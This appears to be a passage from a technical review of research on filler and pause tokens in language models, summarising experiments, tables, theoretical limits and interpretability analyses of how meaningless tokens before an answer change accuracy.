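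The target's position and the filler's content still mattered. With the target in the middle of 64,000 tokens, MiMo-V2.5-Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 68%, while the other three models changed by at most 4 points. When the filler was unanswered problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle. A model surrounded by similar questions may answer the wrong one. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to a filler problem. When Zhang and colleagues added a second copy of the target at the end of an 8,000-token prompt, all nine models returned to within 4 points of their usual accuracy, even though the prompt was no shorter.

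Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, instead shortened existing prompts from BABILong, a test that hides simple facts in up to 32,000 tokens of book text. Arjmandi kept every fact and removed filler until the prompts were a quarter of their original length.

| Model | Score with the full prompt | Score with a quarter of the length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% |
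| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% |

Removing the book text produced statistically significant gains for Haiku and Sonnet, but those gains could come from removing either its length or its content. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 showed no significant gain, so neither the length nor the content of the filler hurt them much on this task, unless the two effects offset each other.

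A study of conversation length separates length from content less well. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions, either immediately or at the end of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. One kind of conversation was meant to test length alone. Its turns had nothing to do with the question's subject, but they did instruct the model how to answer, asking it to confirm that it would not guess, would rely on widely accepted facts and would read the question carefully.

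Longer conversations contained more of these instructions, and some appeared only in the longest. For instance, only the 21-turn version told the model to avoid hedging in its final answer. Accuracy in these conversations improved with length on all three models, possibly because the models followed the added advice. Neergaard and colleagues also measured length in turns, but two conversations with the same number of turns can differ greatly in tokens if one model gives longer replies than another.

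## Dots in place of written reasoning, 2023 to 2024

In the padding experiments, a model had to solve a problem despite the extra text. Other researchers have replaced a model's written reasoning with meaningless tokens to see whether the tokens help.

A chain of thought often improves a model's answers. The intermediate results it writes down may help, or the extra computation that comes with more tokens before the answer may be enough. If the extra computation is enough, the words could be anything, and reading them would reveal little about how the model reached its answer. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length keeps the extra tokens but removes the words.

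### Replacing the reasoning with dots

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this test on a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters. They took multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks and had the model write 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long. They then put the reasoning in the prompt, asked for the single most likely answer, and recorded the probability the model gave to each option.

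The filler condition replaced the reasoning with "..." tokens, each consisting of a space and three full stops. The number of tokens started at zero and rose in steps of five, up to the length of the longest of the 100 reasoning chains for each question.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain from reasoning, in points | Effect of dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 15.3 | No gain |
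| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 1.0 | No gain |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 3.8 | No gain |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | −4.7 | No gain |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 4.4 | Slight drop with more dots |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 2.7 | Slight drop with more dots |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 2.3 | No gain |
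| ARC-Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.8 | No gain |

Dots did not raise accuracy on any task and lowered it slightly on some. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the drops occurred because the model had rarely seen such sequences in training. They conclude that the model did not use the extra computation for helpful unstated reasoning. They also had a language model reword the written reasoning. This hardly changed accuracy, so the benefit of the chain of thought probably didn't depend on its exact phrasing either.

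This result depends mostly on AQuA. On the other seven tasks, written reasoning changed accuracy by less than five points, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy. On ARC-Easy it added only 0.8 points, which left almost no room for dots to show a benefit.

### Counting before the answer

In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, Sachan (2023) had the models write the filler themselves. In a typical prompt, Sachan told the model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to count to 10 before answering, and gave three solved examples that included the counting. Other prompts used the first letters of the alphabet instead of numbers. Sachan also tried dots and stock phrases such as "Certainly, I can assist you with that", but dropped both after poor early results.

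GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 showed no benefit from filler on the mathematics tasks tested, and they often made mistakes in the filler, such as skipping a number. Sachan tested the older GPT-3 models on 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that often need several steps. For these models, Sachan could measure the probability of the correct answer, which should reveal smaller changes than accuracy does, but again found no benefit.

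GPT-4 was the exception, as filler raised its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems by about 10 points. The gain was statistically significant and appeared again with a slightly different prompt. GPT-4 showed no improvement on quadratic sequences, and no obvious trend on greatest common divisors or sums of 10 to 15 numbers.

Nobody has a good explanation for the GSM8K result. In the discussion below Sachan's post, one reader suggested that OpenAI's chat-assistant training might have given GPT-4 habits that hurt its mathematics, and that strange text might push it out of them. Sachan doubted this because GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had undergone similar training but didn't improve with filler. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) later tested GPT-4 on randomly generated arithmetic, where it scored 10.5% without filler and 10.3% with it. Those problems are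 unlike GSM8K's, so the earlier gain may still be real, but it doesn't seem to extend to arithmetic in general.

### More width but no more depth

Filler adds computation, but it doesn't let the model pass results from its top layer back to the bottom for further processing. Information moves up through the model one layer at a time, and a result that reaches the top layer above a dot can't be passed on, because the next token will be another dot whatever the model has computed. This also holds when the model writes the filler itself, as long as the filler is fixed in advance.

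Written reasoning gets around this limit. If the model computes a 6 and writes it down, the 6 enters the bottom layer as a new token, and the model can start another calculation from it. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, compare the two cases for a prompt of $K$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers:

| What comes before the answer | Vectors in each layer | Longest sequence of dependent steps |
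|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $K$ | $L$ |
| $M$ filler tokens | $K + M$ | $L$ |
| $M$ tokens of reasoning | $K + M$ | Roughly $M \cdot L$ |

Dots let a model do more calculations in parallel, while written reasoning also lets it do more calculations one after another. In a model with 24 layers, the longest chain of sequential steps stays at 24 with ten dots but grows to roughly 240 with ten tokens of reasoning.

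Sachan uses greatest common divisors to explain the difference. To find the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18, Euclid's method divides 18 by 12, which leaves 6, and then divides 12 by 6, which leaves 0. The second division needs the remainder from the first. A model with twelve dots could instead use each dot to test whether one number from 1 to 12 divides both 12 and 18. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 would pass, and a later layer would pick the largest. This takes more work in total but fewer steps in a row.

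It also means that the two explanations for chain of thought overlap. A written chain allows more serial computation only because its words carry results from one step to the next. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the words with dots, they removed both the information and the serial steps. Their test could therefore detect a benefit from parallel computation but not from serial computation.

### Training a small model to use dots

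Filler is more likely to help on tasks that suit parallel computation. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) designed two such tasks and trained four-layer Llama models with 34 million parameters on them from scratch.

In their main task, 3SUM, the input is a list of tuples of digits $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. The model must decide whether any three different tuples add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens:

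$$\exists\, i, j, k : \quad x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv \mathbf{0} \pmod{10}$$

One of their examples has four tuples: A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. We can solve it by adding each pair and checking whether the list contains a third tuple that brings the sum to 00.

| Pair | Sum | Tuple needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
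| B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

The answer is "True", because B + C + D gives 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first digit and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second. No row depends on another, so a model could work on all six at once. In the solution Pfau and colleagues describe, the model uses each dot to add one pair in one layer and search for the missing tuple in the next. At the answer position, it then checks whether any of these searches found a match.

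Without dots, the model has far fewer positions for this work. A list of 12 tuples has 66 pairs and 220 triples, but a layer of attention compares tokens only in pairs. On lists of 6, the models learned the task with or without dots. On lists of 12, they reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66% without, which is close to chance on this data. The models without dots went through the training data 25 times and the others 5 times, so a shorter training run doesn't explain their failure.

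Pfau and colleagues also checked whether the dots contained useful results. They froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. On an easier version of the task that needs no filler, the same procedure reached 100% accuracy with 2% of the dots, so the retrained layer was not simply relying on having many dots.

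The models learned this only from a particular kind of training data. Half of their ten million training examples had dots, and the other half had the pair sums written out, as in the table above. Two changes to the data removed the benefit:

- With dots in every example and no written sums, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71% in all three runs, the same as without filler.
- With written solutions in which each step depended on the last, eight of nine runs failed to make use of the dots. (These solutions added up the second digits of a triple only if the first digits came to zero.) The remaining run scored above 95%, but it still reached 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it barely used them.

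People usually write reasoning in which one step depends on another, so a model trained on such text may get little training in the kind of calculation that filler allows.

In the other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model must count the pairs of numbers that added up to zero before the experimenters shifted every digit. A label at the end of the input identifies the shifts, so the model can't start adding while it reads the list. The best of five runs scored 78.7% with no tokens before the answer, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written reasoning. This is weaker evidence about meaningless tokens, because the filler repeated the shifted numbers with dots between them. These repeats came after the label, so the model could undo the shift as it read each number.

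### The theoretical limit

Earlier theoretical work places transformers that answer immediately in a class of problems called $\mathrm{TC}^0$. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and with a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input's length $n$. If we add $n^k$ dots, the circuit gets larger but no deeper, and its size still grows as a power of $n$:

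$$\text{size} = \mathrm{poly}(n + n^k) = \mathrm{poly}(n), \qquad \text{depth} = O(1)$$

Dots therefore can't let a transformer solve problems outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$. Theorists believe these include some basic problems, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. A transformer can solve such problems with a long enough chain of thought.

Pfau and colleagues argue that dots still help with some problems inside the class. The formula for 3SUM has three nested quantifiers because it requires an $i$, a $j$ and a $k$ that together have a certain property. With suitable position information, a transformer can handle $k$ nested quantifiers with $n^k$ dots by giving each combination its own dot. They suspect that a transformer without dots can't solve all such problems, but they have not proved it. In their experiments, a four-layer model failed to learn 3SUM without dots,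 but some setting of its parameters might still work. One theoretical bound they cite would allow a transformer with 10 million parameters to solve lists of up to 10,000 tuples, though they consider that figure unrealistic.

### Pause tokens

Before Pfau and colleagues ran their experiments on artificial puzzles, Goyal and colleagues had trained models to use extra tokens on ordinary language tasks. They added a pause token with its own learned vector and ignored the model's output until the model had processed the last pause.

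Their main model had a billion parameters. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict general text, they inserted pauses at random points until pauses made up 10% of each sequence, and did not train the model to predict them. During fine-tuning on a particular task, they put 10 or 50 pauses after the question. They tried every combination of pretraining and fine-tuning with and without pauses. Where fine-tuning included pauses, the table shows the better of the 10-pause and 50-pause results.

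| Task and measure | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, exact answers | 36.4% | 40.2% | 38.4% | 55.9% |
| CommonsenseQA, exact answers | 26.9% | 28.8% | 27.7% | 34.8% |
| Natural Questions, exact answers | 23.6% | 24.3% | 24.3% | 26.9% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 7.5% | 6.9% | 7.7% | 8.5% |
| HellaSwag, F1 score | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

Pauses in both stages improved eight of nine tasks. The gain was by far the largest on SQuAD, where the model finds answers in a passage. The paper's text gives that gain as 18 points, but the scores in its table differ by 19.5. The one-point gain on GSM8K is about as large as the variation between runs, and taking the better of two pause lengths slightly favours the pause-trained models. Neither problem could explain the SQuAD gain.

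The "pretraining only" column helps separate the effect of the pauses from that of the unusual training. Those models answered without pauses and gained clearly on only two of the nine tasks, so most of the benefit depended on having pauses before the answer. Removing the pauses from a model trained with them in both stages would be a misleading control, because its scores dropped sharply as a result of that training.

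Goyal and colleagues also tested a model that had never trained with pauses by adding 10 or 50 full stops after the question. Like Lanham and colleagues, they found no gain. They suspect that standard pretraining teaches a model to compute its answer quickly and leaves it unable to benefit from a delay.

### What the null results left open

By 2024, the evidence indicated that most language models of 2023 did not benefit from dots or counting on common benchmarks, although GPT-4 on GSM8K was an unexplained exception. It also indicated that a transformer could learn to use such tokens with suitable training. Pfau and colleagues therefore warned against extending the null results to larger models, since the failures might reflect what the tested models had learned rather than a limit of transformers.

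Models trained only on dots scored 71% on 3SUM with lists of 14. Another model with the same design scored at least 98% after training that included the written sums. Anyone who had tested only the first group would have found no filler effect and might have wrongly concluded that dots were useless for 3SUM.

Results also depend on the task. Sachan later thought that choosing BIG-Bench Hard had probably been a mistake because its problems mostly need serial steps. Filler may also both hurt and help a model. If unfamiliar text lowers a model's score by three points and the extra computation raises it by three, the measured effect of filler is zero.

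A null result on a benchmark may not hold for other models. Lanham and colleagues tested *MMLU* and *ARC*, yet *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on these benchmarks with four other models. That figure is the best result from many combinations of model, filler and length, so it overstates the typical gain.

Greenblatt found a measurable benefit from filler in later models, as early as Claude 3 Opus from 2024. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found gains in two large open models without training them to use filler. However, *Think Fast* (2026) reports practically no effect on average across its benchmarks.

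## Filler between question and answer in recent models

Two papers from July 2026 found that many recent models answer some questions better after meaningless filler, without being trained to use it. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with 17 kinds of filler. Brauer and colleagues worked mainly with two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and examined what these models compute at the filler positions. In both papers the model has to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Their evidence supports different explanations of how filler helps.

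### Moving the filler and removing the hint

In the main task of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, models multiply two four-digit numbers. Without written reasoning, most models get over 90% of three-digit products right and cannot do five-digit ones, so scores on four-digit products have room to rise or fall. In a second task, models evaluate a nested expression with five to seven operations. Each task has 1,000 problems, which are the same in every condition.

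The prompt contains ten few-shot examples, each with a question, the filler and the correct answer. After the final question, the researchers prefill the model's reply with the filler and the word "Answer:", so the model's next token has to begin the answer. The baseline has no filler in either the examples or the reply, so 100 tokens of filler make the prompt about 1,100 tokens longer than the baseline.

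For Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers also varied the filler's position and whether the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top) mentioned it. The filler was the word "pause", repeated.

| Condition | Multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Filler after the question, with a hint in the system prompt | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| Filler after the question, no hint | 80.8% | 51.7% |
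| Filler before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |
| Filler written by the model itself | 82.0% | 53.5% |

The paper describes its margins of error as 95% intervals, but they match a single standard error. For the multiplication baseline, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.718 \times 0.282}{1000}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 points, which is the margin the paper prints. A 95% interval is about twice as wide. Even so, the 8.9-point gain on multiplication is much larger than chance would produce, while the 1.6-point gain from filler before the question is not.

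Removing the hint, which told Opus 4.5 to make use of the filler, didn't change its accuracy, so the hint wasn't responsible for the improvement. But the ten examples still showed filler followed by a correct answer, and this control doesn't remove any cue they gave.

Moving the filler before the question controls for length, because the prompt keeps the same added words and only their position changes. If the gain came from a longer prompt or the presence of odd text, filler before the question should have helped too. Brauer and colleagues likewise found no gain from filler before the question in their own experiments.

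The model can't use filler before a question to process that question, because tokens attend only to earlier text. The result is therefore consistent with the model using filler after the question for this purpose. But filler after the question also increases the distance between the question and the answer, and changes the text just before the answer. Moving the filler can't show which of these differences explains the result.

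### Thirteen models and the answers left out

Baherwani and colleagues then tested 13 models with one kind of filler, the numbers from 1 to 100 (about 200 tokens). Asterisks mark models whose providers don't allow prefilling.

| Model | Nested arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% → 91.7% | 65.7% → 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
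| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% → 12.6% | 31.5% → 35.8% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
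| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Judging by the standard errors, filler helped six of the ten models without an asterisk by more than chance would explain on multiplication (GLM-4.7 only barely), and three on nested arithmetic. A model can gain on one task but not the other. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, gained 7.3 points on multiplication and none on nested arithmetic.

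The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is the largest in the table but also the least trustworthy. The researchers were testing answers given without reasoning, so they discarded replies in which a model wrote out its reasoning despite being told to answer immediately. When asked to write the counting filler itself, Opus 4.6 reasoned in about 90% of its replies.

The model probably writes out its reasoning more often on hard problems, rather than at random, so discarding those replies leaves an easier test. In an invented example, a model gets 90% of 500 easy problems right and 30% of 500 hard ones, for 60% overall. If it writes out its reasoning on 85% of the easy problems and 95% of the hard ones, the test keeps 75 easy problems and 25 hard ones. The model scores 75% on those, 15 points higher, although it is no better at either kind of problem.

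The size of the standard error gives away roughly how many replies remained:

$$n \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\text{SE}^2}$$

The paper reports that Opus 4.6 scored 61.7% on arithmetic without filler (standard error 2.4 points) and 91.7% with filler (standard error 3.1 points). Those standard errors correspond to about 410 and 80 problems, respectively. The 30-point gain therefore compares two different selections from the original 1,000 problems, and the second is very small.

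Opus 4.5 allows prefilling, which makes it possible to measure the effect of excluding replies that contain reasoning. When the model was free to reason, it did so in 61% of its replies on the arithmetic task and scored 67.4% on the rest. With "Answer:" prefilled, it reasoned in fewer than 1% of replies and scored 57–58%. Excluding replies therefore accounts for 9 or 10 points of the apparent 21.6-point gain over the baseline. The abstract reports improvements of up to 13 points, which evidently leaves out Opus 4.6's 30-point gain.

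The 7.1-point gain for Opus 4.6 on multiplication is more credible. Both standard errors for that result are consistent with a sample of about 1,000, so the researchers cannot have discarded many replies.

### How the kind of filler matters

Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 fixed filler sequences, including counting, prime numbers, digits of pi, random numbers, animal names, US states and rows of dots. They adjusted each sequence to about the same number of tokens for each model.

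On Qwen3-235B, the ranking of the fillers depended on the number of solved examples in the prompt. With no examples (zero-shot), random numbers and digits of pi lowered accuracy on multiplication. With ten examples, they raised it. More generally, the fillers that did the most harm zero-shot did best with five or ten examples, and the best zero-shot fillers did worst.

| Examples in the prompt | Average change across 17 fillers | Standard deviation between fillers | Fillers that raised accuracy | Fillers that lowered accuracy |
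|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 points | 5.2 points | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | +1.6 points | 1.3 points | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | +0.8 points | 1.2 points | 12 | 5 |
| 20 | +0.1 points | 1.0 points | 9 | 8 |

These figures are for 100 tokens of filler. With ten examples, the differences between fillers are small enough that chance could explain much of them, so their exact order means little. But chance alone would be unlikely to reverse the ranking in both the five-shot and the ten-shot prompts.

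The paper doesn't establish why the ranking reverses. Without examples, the model may treat random digits as part of the multiplication problem, while ten examples may show it where the problem ends. An experimenter who had tested only random-number filler with a zero-shot prompt would have concluded that filler hurts Qwen3-235B.

The effect of filler also varied by task and model. All 17 fillers helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a snippet of code, but none helped it with nested arithmetic, where its baseline was only about 11%. For Opus 4.5, counting was the best filler, and no filler made performance worse. Random tokens helped it on arithmetic but not on multiplication.

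Baherwani and colleagues take the differences between models as a sign that the gain doesn't come from the filler's meaning, which is the same for every model. This argument is weak because two models can respond differently to the same cue.

Filler affected Qwen3.5-397B much more. With ten examples and no filler, the model scored 90.6% on multiplication. Fibonacci numbers, dots and digits of pi raised the score by 1.2 to 1.5 points, which is within the noise. Prime numbers lowered it by 10 points, the repeated word "pause" lowered it by 79, and animal names, fruits and the NATO alphabet lowered it to zero.

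Animal names made the model abandon the short answers in the examples and write extremely long outputs, so a score of zero doesn't mean it lost the ability to multiply. In a mix of animal names and Fibonacci numbers, 25% animal names was enough to cause the long outputs. The measured loss is mainly a failure of format, like the unreadable answers that made some models look sensitive to prompt templates.

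The way a provider runs a model also affects its score. The 90.6% baseline comes from a copy of Qwen3.5-397B that the researchers ran themselves. Through an outside service, the same model scored 99.3% on the same problems, and counting changed that by only 0.1 points. On nested arithmetic, its baseline was 0.9% on their own copy and 18.9% through the service. A filler effect is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline from the same installation.

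### Facts, letters and equations

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with a clear intermediate value so they could later look for it inside the model. Each prompt had five examples, which also contained filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
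| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | See below | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

In one equation problem, "bec" is 50, "cad" is twice "bec" minus 21, and the question asks for twice "cad" minus 29. The model has to compute 100, 79, 158 and 129 before it writes anything. The prompt also defines irrelevant variables. Kimi K2 had an easier version of this task, so its scores are not comparable with DeepSeek V3's.

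DeepSeek V3's accuracy on equations nearly doubled with filler. The table shows the best accuracy across filler lengths, which slightly overstates the benefit, but on this task every length tested produced a significant gain for both models. Gains generally grew with length, levelled off and then shrank when the filler became very long.

The small net gain on two-fact addition hides larger changes. Counting filler made DeepSeek V3 answer correctly on 135 of 1,500 problems that it had got wrong without filler. McNemar's test compares the number of answers that became correct, $b$, with the number that became wrong, $c$:

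$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The paper reports a p-value of about 0.0005, which corresponds to a $\chi^2$ of about 12. With $b = 135$, $c$ must be about 80, so filler also made about 80 correct answers wrong. Some of the changes in both directions may be noise.

On one-fact addition, dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well. When the researchers scrambled the numbers or letters, accuracy levelled off about 10 points lower, though still above the baseline. Scrambling keeps the symbols and changes their order, so length can't explain the gap. Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler has to be a sequence that doesn't disrupt the model. (They measured length in symbols. A number takes two tokens and a dot takes one, so their counting filler was longer than their dots for the same nominal length.)

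The effect also appeared in Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing, when the researchers suppressed its reasoning. Prefilled filler raised its accuracy on equations from 31% to 46%. When the model had to write the filler itself, 71% of its replies followed the required format. Those replies scored 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with the numbers from 1 to 25. Excluding the other replies could have biased these scores, but the close match with the prefilled result suggests it made little difference. Qwen3 480B improved only on letter positions, from 43% to 47%, and not on addition.

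Filler helps most with equations, even though each step depends on the one before and dots can't increase the number of steps a model can perform in sequence. DeepSeek V3 already has about 60 layers, more than enough in principle for four short steps. Filler gives it more positions at which to attempt those same steps.

### What the model computes at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues first measured attention in DeepSeek V3. Without filler, up to 15.8% of the attention from the position where the model produces its answer went to the question. With filler, this fell to 3–4% at the same layer, while 13% went to the filler with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. The filler positions also attended to the question. The researchers describe this as a relay, in which information passes from the question to the filler and then to the answer. Attention weights alone can't establish this, because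 even useless tokens receive some attention.

They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a vector from an intermediate layer to get a probability for every token. In two-fact addition with ten dots, the first atomic number was easiest to read early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both numbers were usually readable but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

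The first number was clearest at the label "Filler:" before the dots, where it was the top number in 78.7% of correctly answered examples. Formatting around the filler can evidently serve the same purpose as the filler itself.

For equations, the lens showed the steps in the same order of layers with and without dots. Without dots, the steps appeared in a single pass at the answer position, while with dots they were spread over the dot positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared in the lens just before the model wrote it. The comparison uses averaged lens results from one task, but it agrees with the account of filler as extra width.

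A number can be readable at a position without the model using it. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers replaced the filler's keys and values in one question (the target) with those from another (the donor). Suppose the target is the age at which Mozart died plus 40, and the donor is the atomic number of silicon plus 40. The correct answers are 75 and 54. The dots are the same in both prompts, so if their keys and values held nothing about the question, replacing them would have no effect. If they hold the retrieved fact and the model relies on it, the replacement should push the answer towards 54.

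In 500 pairs of one-fact problems with 100 dots, the transplant raised the donor's answer from 96th to 11th place among the tokens DeepSeek V3 might write next, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In 409 pairs of equation problems, the transplant raised the donor's answer from 236th to 15th place. It changed the target's answer in 34.7% of those pairs, but the model gave the donor's answer in only 6.4%, so most of the changed answers were some other number.

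The most precise version used two-fact problems that shared one element and differed in the other. The filler of 50 dots took up 53 positions, including its formatting. The next table shows the results when the first element differed.

| Positions transplanted | Number of positions | Places gained by the donor's answer | Model gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the filler | 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
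| Only those where the first number was readable | 12 | 65 | 4.4% |
| All the others | 41 | 12 | 0.0% |

If any disturbance to the filler were enough to change the answer, disturbing the 41 other positions should also have had a large effect. These results are strong evidence that DeepSeek V3 stores facts about the question at particular filler positions and uses them when it answers.

The transplants are weaker evidence about the gain in accuracy. With filler present, the model may read a fact from the dots that it would otherwise have worked out at the answer position. A transplant would then change the answer even if using the dots had not improved accuracy. The low rate of complete swaps also suggests that the model doesn't rely on the dots alone, which is expected, since the answer position can still attend to the question itself.

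Baherwani and colleagues found related signs in Qwen3-235B on the variable-counting task. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from the average of the vectors at the filler positions. At layer 75, the probe was right 70.0% of the time when the filler was animal names, which helped the model a lot, and 54.7% of the time when it was Fibonacci numbers, which helped little. Without filler, a probe was right 56.0% of the time, and chance was 20%.

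They also replaced the Fibonacci vectors with animal vectors at one layer at a time. Replacing them at any of the first 30 or so layers recovered over 90% of the accuracy difference, while replacing them at layer 70 or later recovered none. The researchers infer that the benefit arises in early layers. But the early result was almost bound to occur, because swapping all the filler vectors near the bottom of the model is nearly the same as swapping the words. The later decline is more informative because it suggests that the filler's useful information has already passed to the rest of the model by layer 70.

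The order of the filler also mattered. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the gain, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

### A gain without access to the question

An experiment by Baherwani and colleagues shows that filler can help even when the model can't use it to work on the question. They masked attention so that the filler tokens couldn't attend to anything before them, including the question. The filler's vectors therefore couldn't contain any intermediate results. The answer position could still attend to both the question and the filler.

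In a zero-shot multiplication test, Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with counting as filler, and 60.7% with counting behind the mask. A 3.6-point gain on 1,000 problems is only about 1.6 standard errors, so accuracy alone is weak evidence. But the log-probability of the correct answer, a more sensitive measure, rose by 0.630 without the mask and 0.641 with it.

A second set of masking runs shows larger gains. The zero-shot scores were 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with counting and 48.8% with the same mask, so the gain again persisted under masking. However, the baseline is 15.5 points lower than in the first set for what appears to be the same model, task and prompt, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Each masked score should therefore be compared only with the baseline from its own run, because a comparison across the two tables would show a large spurious effect.

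Small differences within the second set also mean little. The set includes four runs of counting without a mask, which should be repeats of one condition, and their scores range from 47.2% to 50.8%. When the researchers stopped the filler tokens from attending to one another, the score fell by 2.7 points. They took this as a hint that the tokens build on each other, but the drop is smaller than the 3.6-point spread among the repeats.

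Masking was less informative for prompts with ten examples. With digits of pi as filler, accuracy was slightly below the baseline even without a mask, so there was no gain to trace. Random numbers raised accuracy slightly, and preventing the filler from attending to the final question didn't reduce that gain.

Both papers' results can be right. Donor and target had the same filler, so the transplants rule out any explanation in which the filler acts the same way for every question, such as a change in positions. The mask rules out any explanation that needs the filler to process the question. The first result comes from DeepSeek V3 on facts and equations, with five examples in the prompt. The second comes from Qwen3-235B on multiplication, with no examples. Filler could easily help for different reasons in these two cases, or for both reasons at once in others.

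A direct test would apply Baherwani and colleagues' mask, which stops the dots from attending to the question, to DeepSeek V3 while it solves equations. If the 30-point gain vanished, the intermediate values in the dots would be responsible for it. If most of the gain remained, the values revealed by the transplants would be real but would explain little of the gain. Neither paper reports this experiment.

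### Other ways filler could help

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that when filler can't process the question, it may help by redistributing attention or changing positions. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) proposes another mechanism. It studies meaningless tokens placed before the question and attributes the improvement to shifts in the activations of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token's vector separately. Changing those activations directly produces similar gains. If this explanation is right, this kind of gain doesn't require extra positions, and filler is just one way to put the model into a better state.

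The filler here comes between the question and the answer, whereas in the July 2026 results, filler before the question made no difference for Opus 4.5 or on Brauer and colleagues' tasks. The two lines of work may be measuring different effects with the same method.

*From Noise to Diversity* inserts random vectors that don't correspond to any word. On mathematics problems, these sometimes worked about as well as soft prompts, which are inserted vectors optimised for a task. According to the paper, an unfamiliar input makes the model's first few tokens less predictable, so repeated attempts follow more varied lines of reasoning and at least one is more likely to succeed. This explanation can't account for the gains in immediate answers above, where each problem gets one attempt and no written reasoning. But it does show that an improvement after a meaningless insertion need not involve computation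 at the inserted positions.

A similar difficulty arises with smaller models. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* tested six fillers, including spaces, full stops and line breaks, on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The prompts contained no few-shot examples. The table gives accuracy on the ARC science questions when spaces were inserted just before the word "Answer:".

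| Spaces added | SmolLM2 1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.7% | 78.6% | 95.2% |
| 64 | 53.0% | 80.3% | 95.1% |
| 256 | 52.9% | 81.0% | 95.2% |
| 1,024 | – | 71.8% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | – | 25.7% | 36.8% |

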